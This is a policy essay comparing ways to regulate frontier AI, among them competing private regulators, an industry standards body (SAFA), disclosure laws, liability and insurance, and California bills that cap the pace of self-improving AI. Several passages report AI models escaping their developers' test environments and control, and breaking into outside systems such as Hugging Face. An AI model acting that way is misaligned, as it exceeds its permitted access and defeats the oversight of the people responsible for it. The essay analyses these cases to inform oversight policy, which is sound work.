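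### Regulatory markets

Hassabis would have one main standards body, whereas in a regulatory market several private regulators compete. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed such a market for AI in 2019. Under their proposal, the government sets a required result, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. Competition gives the regulators a commercial reason to invent cheaper and better tests, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose results are too poor.

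Judging regulators by their safety records could work well for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for officials to compare accident rates. Catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose the models approved by a lax regulator carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and those approved by a strict one carry 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% (0.99¹⁰) under the lax regulator and about 99% (0.999¹⁰) under the strict one. The government would probably see two clean records, but developers would know which regulator was easier to satisfy.

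Officials would have to check the regulators more directly. They could, for example, give each one a model with a hidden dangerous skill and see which regulators find it. This would take much of the expertise the government hoped to buy, but far fewer people than testing every model.

A related California bill, SB 813, would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support for the bill on 9 September 2026 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. By then the bill had passed the legislature and was on its way to Governor Newsom. OpenAI would still prefer federal standards for these assessors, partly because the assessors would handle highly sensitive information.

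### Expertise, speed and learning

Few people can test a frontier model properly, and many of them work for the companies that build such models. Hassabis argues that industry money would let the new body hire world-class staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests. A government agency would struggle to match the new body's salaries and would depend more on the administration in office. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months in the job, and Kahn reports that the centre was thought to have lost influence in fights within the administration.

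Khan lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers as things the government has and a private body lacks, but notes that officials don't have the developers' methods, staff or access to models. This is a fairly good argument for a joint body, and Hassabis's plan includes federal agencies for that reason. It is a weaker argument for industry funding, since Congress could charge the companies a fee and give the money to CAISI.

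Speed is probably the plan's greatest attraction, since few agencies revise their rules every quarter. But Khan points out that an agency can't rewrite binding requirements at will. Federal law generally requires it to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons. FINRA's important rules also go through public comment at the SEC. Hassabis's body could therefore lose much of its speed once passing its tests became compulsory. Congress could avoid this by writing only the goal into law and leaving the tests to the body.

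The voluntary phase would also let the testers make mistakes with less serious consequences. They could pass Larch, then watch how people used it over the next six months to find out what the tests had missed. If the law already required a pass, a bad test would block safe models or give dangerous ones official approval. The weakness is that careful companies are the most likely to volunteer, so the testers would learn least about less careful developers, the ones they most need to understand.

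Politics may matter as much as any of these arguments. The Trump administration has rejected licensing, and David Sacks, its former AI adviser, usually opposes anything that resembles it. Yet Sacks thought Hassabis's idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussion. Kahn has doubts about the FINRA model but thinks it may be the closest thing to regulation that this administration will accept.

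### Who pays the examiner

FINRA's record is open to criticism. Kahn recounts that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, once its head of enforcement, said that some large firms found it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding misconduct, but Bennett's complaint is harder to dismiss.

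None of this proves that a government regulator would have been stricter. Hassabis's supporters can also cite the independent majority he proposes for the board, but FINRA's public governors already outnumber its industry governors, and the complaints have continued.

The conflict could be worse in AI because so few companies would fund the body. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and no small firm can do it much harm by withholding its fees. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If five shared the cost equally and one left after a bad result, the body would lose a fifth of its budget. A compulsory levy would remove most of that threat, but it would require a law, and the voluntary phase exists partly to avoid waiting for one.

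Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the safety research organisation LawZero, understands the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary testing but says the plan needs "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory testing. Hassabis writes only that compulsory testing "could quickly follow", without giving a date or saying who would decide when the tests are good enough. If the companies had a say in that decision, they could keep delaying the requirement by finding more problems with the tests.

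Congress could make testing compulsory on a set date unless an independent panel found the tests unsound. The exception would address an objection Hassabis might raise, that a fixed date could force a bad test on everyone. The deadline would also give the companies a reason to improve the tests quickly, whereas under an open-ended plan they could delay compulsory testing by working slowly.

Competitors have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Exempting models below the frontier protects most start-ups, but as Khan notes of OpenAI's blueprint, testing still adds to the cost of reaching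 the frontier. If the incumbents also choose the benchmarks, they help decide which rivals bear that cost.

### From a draft order to SAFA

In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a federal version of the plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop and which would put a standards body under the SEC. The draft executive order then stalled. Li's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology news site The Information, attributes this to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

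*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 September that the three companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of the year or early in 2027. SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not said what SAFA could do to a member that broke the rules.

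Li adds that the working group hadn't settled whether SAFA would test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources. The group also didn't expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of evaluations. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Christiano's two roles show how small the pool of experts is and how hard it would be to staff SAFA with people who have no ties to the companies.

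Without federal oversight or compulsory membership, SAFA could not enforce its decisions the way FINRA does. If Larch failed SAFA's tests, its maker could resign and sell Larch the next day. Resigning would be embarrassing, and big customers or insurers might insist on a certificate, but neither would necessarily stop a company with a valuable product. Lehane wrote that industry standards should "complement—not replace" mandatory federal rules, which is sensible if Congress passes those rules.

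As of early December 2026, no developer needs a pass from SAFA or any similar body to release a model in the United States. The companies that signed the White House's Joint Commitment have until 31 December to hire external auditors. SAFA is supposed to certify those auditors, but if it opens in early 2027, the companies will already have chosen them.

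## The case against requiring approval before release

SAFA won't be able to keep a model off the American market, and some people think nobody should have that power. One camp wants binding law that requires published safety frameworks, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but not approval before release. The other would rely on voluntary cooperation, existing laws, and lawsuits when something goes wrong.

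### Evidence first, rules later

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the first position. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened the experts who wrote the report. It takes no side on any particular bill. Because regulation can come too early or too late, it favors starting with laws that produce evidence, as SB 53 later did.

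A legislature that set a release standard in 2024 would mostly have been guessing which tests mattered, because little evidence was public. An index that year scored 14 large developers on how much they disclosed. They averaged 47% for information about their models' risks, 31% for what they did to reduce those risks, and 15% for what happened once people were using the models.

Suppose instead that Larch's maker and its rivals have to report every time a model breaks out of its test environment. After a year the state has 20 reports, 14 of which involve the same mistake, such as leaving a password where the model could find it. The state can then require developers to fix that mistake. This rule is narrow and costs developers little. Nobody had to foresee the problem to write it, whereas an approval law passed a year earlier might well have tested for something else.

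Company reports can only contain what companies know and are willing to admit, so Bommasani and colleagues want other sources too. Thousands of outside researchers would test models if they could, but developers' terms of service often forbid it, and a researcher who finds a flaw may lose access or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a legal safe harbour for this work. Employees who report problems also need protection, including when a company releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may not be illegal. Near misses could be reported as they are in aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the FAA.

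Much of this should cost companies little, because they already produce the information for their own use. That helps explain why the approach appeals to people who usually dislike regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, OpenAI describes its plan to turn the state laws into a national one as "reverse federalism".

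The history of tobacco recounted in the California Report shows why disclosure isn't enough. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research, but publicly stressed uncertainty and lobbied for a single mild line on cigarette packets instead of a stronger warning. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that someone independent has to check companies' claims.

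The report's success stories give mixed support to opponents of prior approval. Pesticide regulation, one of those successes, weakens their case because American manufacturers generally need a registration from the Environmental Protection Agency before they can sell a pesticide. Seat belts support it better. Since 1968 federal law has required them in new cars, but the manufacturer certifies that a car meets the standard, and the government can order a recall if it doesn't. Under a similar AI law, the state would write the safety standard and companies could release models without waiting for approval, though the state couldn't recall open-weight models.

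### What a year of SB 53 changed

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a report on how to put SB 53 into practice. Three of its writers had also worked on the California Report. Ziosi and her co-authors still think the law was the right first step, but they also want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. None of these steps by itself would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

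Each addresses a real weakness. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from insiders and the Attorney General's suspicions. The tips are less dependable than they sound because late amendments narrowed whom the law protects, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A programmer outside the safety team who learned the company had skipped a test on Larch might not qualify for protection.

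Incident reporting also misses most sandbox escapes that hurt nobody. A disclosure law would have even more trouble catching dangers from automated research, because they could develop inside a company between quarterly summaries.

California's government went further eight days after the Carnegie report. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for the state to take over from companies in setting baseline safety standards. Developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Newsom had also recently signed SB 813, the bill on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors.

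The first camp can fairly call this a success, because its plan was always to gather evidence and then write rules. But the announcement cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. The law meant to gather evidence contained no general requirement to report such events, which seem to have led the state to change its position.

Supporters of certification also reply that some evidence comes only from a disaster. Bommasani and colleagues largely accept this. They note that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage, and they count simulations and adversarial tests as evidence. If a well-run test shows that Larch can shut down a power grid, a government that follows their principles can act before there is a blackout.

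The part of the transparency-first case that holds up is its argument that disclosure should come before certification. A certifier needs trained auditors, incident data and some experience of which tests predict trouble, and disclosure laws are a good way to get them. A detailed release standard written in 2023 would probably have been bad. But the approach doesn't set in advance how much evidence is enough to move to the next step, so a company that dislikes it can always ask for another year of reports.

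### The case for lawsuits and voluntary testing

The second camp opposes the approval requirement itself. Lyons (2026) wrote *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* for AEI on 8 May, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering formal approval of new models. He accepts that models like Mythos pose clear risks, but argues that officials can't measure those risks well enough to certify a model as safe, and that the cost of trying would fall hardest on start-ups. In his account, Anthropic found the danger in its own tests and restricted access without a government order because a company has a reputation and a business to protect. When companies fail to prevent harm, the people harmed can sue. Their cases help show which capabilities and design choices cause injury, and industry standards develop from the results. Lyons admits that this process is slower and messier than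 licensing, but thinks it adapts better.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) argued for voluntary vetting before release and doubted that the president had the legal authority to compel it. The administration's June order took a voluntary approach. The doubt about authority is a good objection to requiring vetting by executive order, but Congress could remove it by passing a statute.

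The argument from reputation has held up worst. Anthropic behaved as Lyons describes, but one company's restraint doesn't bind its competitors. Hatheway, in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, replies that self-regulation fails when commercial incentives conflict with public safety, and wants independent testing that doesn't rely on the company's word. By September OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, was asking Congress for mandatory evaluations and saying that voluntary measures are not enough, which makes it hard to rest a case on companies' good judgement.

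### Regulating uses instead of models

A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital's security team or a criminal attacking the hospital. The harm from an attack depends on whether the hospital has installed its patches, keeps backups and can treat patients using paper records. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a knife, which poses a different hazard on a playground than elsewhere. Opponents of mandatory approval before release conclude that rules should apply where people use AI, and that regulators who already understand hospitals, banks or power companies should write them.

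In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) makes the same distinction between the use of AI and its development. Governments can regulate domestic uses, and already do. He thinks the usual regulatory tools are much weaker against the development of ever more capable systems, because that happens at a global frontier.

This argument is right about many harms. If a bank uses Larch to reject loan applicants unfairly, the bank is easy to find and a regulator already supervises it. Testing Larch before release would reveal little about how the bank will use it. But while the health regulator can tell hospitals to patch their software faster, it can't make a ransomware gang apply for approval, and no sector's regulator is responsible for a model that escapes from its developer's sandbox.

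Howell (2026) argues more modestly in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, also for AEI, that managing risk across the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't be expected to do it alone. A supporter of certification could agree with all of that. Hospitals, for example, need better defences whatever the law on releases is, because attackers may steal a model or use a foreign one. The case for regulating how AI is used therefore supports limiting certification to a few dangers that no other regulator can reach, as Anthropic proposes, but does little to support having no certification at all.

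### Small companies and the cost of waiting

Much of the cost of an approval system is fixed. If certifying a model costs $10 million, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 25% for a start-up that earns $40 million. In 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme. Lyons doesn't doubt that Altman was sincere, but says the request surprised economists less than most people, because established firms have often welcomed regulation that keeps competitors out.

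Supporters of certification respond by proposing to exempt smaller developers. ARI would cover only developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. For such a company, the same $10 million fee would be at most a tenth of its training spending. The exemption would therefore answer most of the objection about fees.

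Waiting is a bigger problem than the fee. An established company can sell its older models while a new one is under review. A start-up that has spent everything on its first frontier model must pay its staff for two months with nothing to sell. This start-up is too big for the exemption, yet it is the sort of competitor that could weaken the incumbents. A short, fixed deadline for the review would help it more than a lower fee.

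Lyons also argues that if every model has to meet the same licensing requirements, companies will design similar products and have fewer ways to compete. For example, if the standard assumes that a model refuses dangerous requests while a second program watches the user's account, a developer that invents a safer method would have to wait for the standard to change. A standard that specifies only the result a model must achieve would leave more room for invention but would be harder to write.

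Delay also hurts people the model would have helped. Suppose a model could save ten lives a day by helping hospitals diagnose patients and repair their computer systems. A 60-day review would then lead to 600 deaths that the model could have prevented. If the disaster that the review might prevent would kill 100,000 people, the review must cut the probability of that disaster by 0.6 percentage points to save as many lives as the delay loses. For an ordinary chatbot, the reduction would be close to zero, so the review would do more harm than good. For a model that can break into power grids, a reduction of that size is believable, though nobody could measure it.

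The law can avoid some of the harm from delay. According to Bommasani and colleagues, pesticide regulation allows conditional registrations and emergency exemptions so that farmers don't lose their crops while regulators work. An AI law could also let hospitals and software maintainers use Larch during the review, much as Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview.

If attackers can already download an equally capable model elsewhere, holding Larch back takes a tool away from most defenders and very little from attackers. This is the strongest part of the argument against delay. It suggests that a certifier should assess how much danger a model adds to what is already available.

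### What officials can know before release

Lyons, drawing on Howell's work, distinguishes risk, which has a probability that someone can estimate, from uncertainty. A drug's chemical properties are fixed, so trials can measure its dangers fairly well. A language model responds to a nearly unlimited range of inputs, and even its developer can't predict all its mistakes. Models still make up facts after years of effort to stop them. Lyons doubts that a government programme could find and remove failures that people with full access to the model can't, and thinks a certificate would give the public a false sense of security.

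The contrast with drugs is weaker than it looks. A drug with fixed chemistry can still affect patients differently, and some side effects appear only after millions of people have taken it. The FDA approves drugs despite this uncertainty when it judges that their benefits outweigh the dangers found so far.

More seriously, the argument undermines the rest of Lyons's case. If developers can't predict what their models will do, they can't reliably police themselves either, and a court would struggle to say what precautions they should have taken. His best example also supports the opposite conclusion, because Anthropic discovered what Mythos Preview could do by testing it before release, and an independent team with the same access could have run the same test.

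Still, he is right that tests can show that Larch is dangerous more easily than that it is safe, because they give only a lower bound on a model's abilities. This uncertainty is a strong objection to a licence that requires proof of safety, but a weak one to a power to block a model once a test has shown that it is dangerous. Opponents may distrust that power for other reasons. The Cato Institute (2026), for instance, expects an AI version of the FDA to punish companies that are out of political favour.

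### When the damage is larger than the company

Liability has an advantage over approval because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows more about its model than any official. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and it can choose the cheapest precaution without anyone having to agree on a test. This incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds the value of everything the company owns.

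Suppose Larch's maker has assets of $3 billion. If it releases Larch as it is, there's a 1% chance that someone will use the model in an attack that does $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million. For $200 million, the company could add safeguards that cut the chance to 0.1% and the expected harm to $50 million. Spending $200 million to prevent $450 million of expected harm is worthwhile for society.

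The company's own calculation is different, because it can't pay out more than $3 billion. The safeguards reduce its expected payment from $30 million, which is 1% of $3 billion, to $3 million. They save the company $27 million but cost $200 million, so a company that thinks only about money won't install them. If the attack happens, the victims will recover at most 6% of their losses and the company will go bankrupt.

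Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In this example, the company would need assets of about $22 billion before the threat of a lawsuit made the safeguards worth buying. Liability therefore restrains the richest developers most and start-ups least. It burdens new competitors less than licensing does, but it does so by leaving more of the risk with the public.

The numbers also hold only if victims win their lawsuits. Victims would have to show that Larch was involved, which may be hard if the attackers covered their tracks, and a court may decide that the criminals, rather than the developer, caused the loss.

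Defenders of liability can make the good reply that insurance should be compulsory. Suppose the law requires the company to have $50 billion of cover before it releases Larch. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $500 million without the safeguards and $50 million with them. The safeguards cost $200 million and reduce the premium by $450 million, so the company installs them. Bommasani and colleagues mention insurance only in passing, as a way to strengthen market incentives for public safety.

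An AI catastrophe would be difficult to insure in practice because insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are none. Few would accept $50 billion of risk on one product, especially when a single flaw could lead to thousands of claims on the same day. Nuclear power faces a similar problem, and American law deals with it by requiring each operator to buy private insurance, spreading larger losses across the industry and capping total liability. Developers could set up a similar pool, but a cap would bring back part of the original problem, because they would not be liable for losses above it.

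A sensible insurer would insist on seeing Larch's test results, and would probably run its own tests, before agreeing to cover it. A developer that couldn't get insurance couldn't release its model, so compulsory insurance is also a system of prior approval, run by insurers instead of an agency. The second camp may prefer insurers because they compete and stand to lose their own money if they are wrong. But anyone who relies on compulsory insurance to make liability work has accepted a requirement for approval before release.

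History suggests that courts are slow as well. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread to 5% to 10% of computers on the internet within a day. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses his program exploited remained. Tobacco companies settled with the American states in 1998, more than forty years after the evidence against smoking became strong. The settlement cost them at least $200 billion over its first 25 years and may have deterred other companies, but it came too late for many smokers.

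Liability works best for harm that is common, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for, and in those cases it may well be better than certification. The two also combine easily, as long as passing a test doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. ARI would write that condition into federal law, so that a developer that learned of a new danger after certification would still have a reason to act.

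### Britain's dependence on foreign models

Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, raised a different objection when he rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026. He said that removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law, according to Corbett (2026) in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, describes the interview as coming at the end of a week of warnings from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

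Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, reports Reynolds's view that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and, some time later, in China. A British law wouldn't stop anyone from building them there. If it led developers not to release their models in Britain, the country would lose access to the best ones, which Reynolds called "counterproductive". EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) adds that he prefers to rely on the regulators of individual industries.

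The threat that companies will delay or withhold models is believable. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have sometimes released new models late there or not at all. But Britain had no frontier testing law at the time, so such a law can't have caused the British delays. Refusing to pass one won't guarantee access either. The US government can also cut Britain off, as it showed in June when it used export controls to suspend access to one of Anthropic's models.

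Whether a developer would leave a market depends more on time than on fees. Suppose a model would earn $40 million a year in profit in Britain, and a British test costs $10 million and delays release by three months. If a better model replaces it after a year, the developer has nine months of sales and still makes $20 million after paying for the test. If a better model replaces it after six months, the developer has only three months of sales and earns $10 million, just enough to cover the test. A small market that requires a slow test for a fast-changing product could easily lose that product.

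Britain could reduce that burden by accepting test results from a trusted ally, or by making the AI Security Institute's voluntary tests compulsory. Requiring the same tests on the same schedule would add little for developers that already take part, and it would give Britain some power over the companies that refuse.

Reynolds's own government has been less cautious elsewhere. In October it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A developer that would leave Britain over a testing law might find this clause just as alarming.

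The access argument is strong when a middle-sized country acting alone would make developers wait. It is much weaker for countries that act together, and it hardly applies to the United States, where American developers have their offices, most of their staff and many of their largest customers.

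## The case for slowing or stopping development

Certification, disclosure and liability mostly concern models that a company has already built. Some people think that is too late and want the law to limit how fast developers make models more capable, or to ban some kinds of AI. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed the first, milder proposal.

### Why checking each model may not be enough

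A model can do damage before it is released. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over experimental models that allegedly escaped the company's control and broke into Hugging Face and other systems. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models reached outside networks, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A certificate required only at release wouldn't have stopped the experimental models. The SAFE draft and AB 1 address part of this problem by requiring the check before internal use.

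Earlier checks still depend on testers who understand what they are testing. If a model is much better than its testers at finding flaws in software, they will never think of some of the attacks it could carry out. Checking can be easier than doing, but it requires an exact claim to check. A computer can verify a mathematical proof that no person could have found only because the proof makes such a claim. Nobody has stated "this model won't turn against its operators" that exactly. This argument is strong for models far beyond human ability and weaker for Mythos Preview, whose dangerous skills Anthropic's testers did find.

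Checking models one at a time also does little to limit the overall pace. Suppose an evaluator passes any model that adds only a little danger to what is already on sale, and each new model is 30% more capable than the last. All of them might pass, but after ten releases models would be about 14 times as capable (1.3¹⁰), and hospitals would have had no extra time to prepare. A strict absolute standard would avoid this, because a model would fail if its safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities. But if the standard applied only at release, the company could keep building more capable models for its own use.

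### What company leaders asked for in September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He had changed his mind over the previous few months, partly because AI had advanced so fast since about the summer. He did not propose stopping, and expected progress to "still seem fast". Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reports that Amodei also asked for independent auditors and global cooperation on rules.

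*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication on 12 September. Elon Musk, who heads the company formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of the three offered a plan, and it was unclear whether their companies agreed on what "slow" meant. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further, with a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

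Investors seem to have taken the calls seriously. AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report in Ya Libnan. President Trump said the same day that the government already had adequate powers.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race for customers and investors is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. If everyone slowed equally, the leader would keep its lead. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their statements would otherwise look like another attempt at regulatory capture.

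Sacks's challenge is only partly fair. A company that slows down alone loses customers to competitors that don't, which is a good reason to ask for a law. But a company can take smaller steps alone, and these would be better evidence of sincerity than an endorsement on social media. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists voluntary actions by Anthropic alongside proposed principles for legislation.

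*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles. Three of them would fit in a certification law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. The other two, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a general pacing of the frontier, could hold back even a company whose models had passed every test.

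### SB 27's limits on research

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would make pacing a legal requirement. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, and its sponsors include Bonta. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes the bill's two main limits, which would start on 1 April 2027. They would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Becker expects the limits to cover five companies.

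One limit caps the share of a company's computing power that goes to frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank. If the cap were 40% and Larch's maker now used 60%, the company would have to cut its research computing by a third. But if its total computing power doubles every year, its research computing would return to the old level in log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.58 years, so a fixed cap would set it back about seven months without permanently slowing its growth. The company could also raise its allowance by buying more chips to serve customers. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom Mowshowitz cites, has mixed feelings about the bill because of these caps. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review the limits every quarter, so it could tighten a cap that had stopped working.

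The other limit is a waiting period after a developer last changes a model's weights. During that time the company may train the model further, evaluate it, sell it or use it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate frontier research. If the wait is four months and the company finishes a model on 1 May 2027, it can sell the model that day but can't use it to help design a successor until 1 September. Certification at release would instead keep the model from customers until it passed, while letting the company's researchers use it immediately.

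The waiting period matters more as AI speeds up research. If each generation takes 12 months to build and needs help from the one before, a four-month wait lengthens the cycle by a third, to 16 months. If AI has cut the work to two months, the same wait triples the cycle to six months. Lifland and colleagues therefore expect the cap to slow progress immediately, and the waiting period to have a larger effect once AI does most of the research.

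From July 2027, the emergency office could add other limits on the rate of progress or require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. The office would also have to decide what counts as safety work. Making Larch follow instructions more reliably, for example, improves both its safety and its sales.

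Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, which makes their list of its weaknesses more persuasive. Both limits exempt models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Because training methods improve quickly, a new model just under that threshold might be better at research than the larger, older models that companies could use after the wait. Start-ups could also do research with a big developer's newest model and give that developer the results.

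The fines are large compared with those in existing state laws. Each violation could draw a daily fine of up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. At $1 million a day, a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

Lifland and colleagues hope, "quite optimistically", that the bill would gain about a year. They also fear that April is too late, since one of them thinks there is an even chance that AI will be a superhuman researcher by May 2027. Such precise forecasts deserve some scepticism. Even April is ambitious, though, because California bills normally take effect the following January, so the legislature would probably need a two-thirds majority in each house to pass this one as an urgent measure.

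### Moratoriums and limits on capability

Mowshowitz says that SB 11, another California bill, would impose an outright moratorium. It appears to be Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, which *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) describes as a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement.

Such a ban needs a precise definition. Developers already use AI to write code, some of which trains the next model. A broad definition would make it illegal for a programmer to ask Larch to fix an error in a training program. A narrow definition might cover only research with no human involvement, and a company could avoid it by having someone approve each step without reading it. SB 27 relies mostly on measurable quantities instead, such as computing power and number of days, which leaves less room to argue about what a researcher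 was doing.

The SAFE AI Act draft in Congress would let CAISI limit the pace of development, and so how quickly capabilities grow. This targets the danger more directly than a cap on computing power, because a company that found a much better training method would still have to obey the limit. But the regulator would need a reliable way to measure capabilities. A rule allowing METR's time horizon to double no more than once a year, for example, would have been hard to enforce above 16 hours, where METR's measurements became unreliable. A developer also can't know exactly how capable a model will be before training it, so the regulator would have to check during training or bar the company from using a model it had already built.

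### ControlAI's licences and prohibitions

The advocacy group ControlAI would go further than any of these bills. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three kinds of licence. To train any model using more than 10²⁵ operations, a developer would need a training licence and plans for reducing risk and shutting the model down. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the application didn't significantly increase the model's abilities.

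Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. A data centre would reach the threshold with about 250 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that speed, it would take 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which a model requires a training licence. A low threshold makes sense because a developer could otherwise split a large run among many small sites, but this one would also cover many organisations that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

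ControlAI would also prohibit four things, even in models too small to need a licence:

- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.
- AI without a safety case showing that it won't use its dangerous capabilities.
- AI that can escape its designated environment, or that has access to outside systems the regulator considers unsafe.
- AI that improves or develops other AI.

The regulator could revoke licences, delete systems and pursue criminal charges against developers that broke these rules. A safety board would set the thresholds and could order shutdowns.

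The training licence is a form of prior approval required before the model exists, and the safety-case rule resembles what OpenAI says it hopes to develop. The ban on superhuman AI differs from both because no test result would earn an exemption. People who believe nobody can control such a system have no reason to want it certified. Everyone else will probably find the ban too blunt, and it would be hard to apply to a model that is far better than people at mathematics but worse at running a shop.

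### Can anyone verify the limits?

A regulator can estimate a company's total computing power from its chip purchases and electricity use. The share used for research is much harder to estimate, because the same chip can serve customers and run experiments at different times of day. SB 27 would require monthly reports on this split, but independent verification would start only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit, and each developer could choose the counting method that made its research look smallest.

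AB 1 would place evaluators inside the company, where they could see how its chips were being used. Pacing development therefore depends on many of the same mechanisms as certification. Newsweek notes that the two California bills have the same main sponsors, and a legislature that wanted SB 27's limits to work would have good reason to pass both.

### Foreign rivals

Berkowitz found no sign of a similar change of mind in China. Amodei accepts that this limits how far democracies can slow down. He warned that if they give up more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

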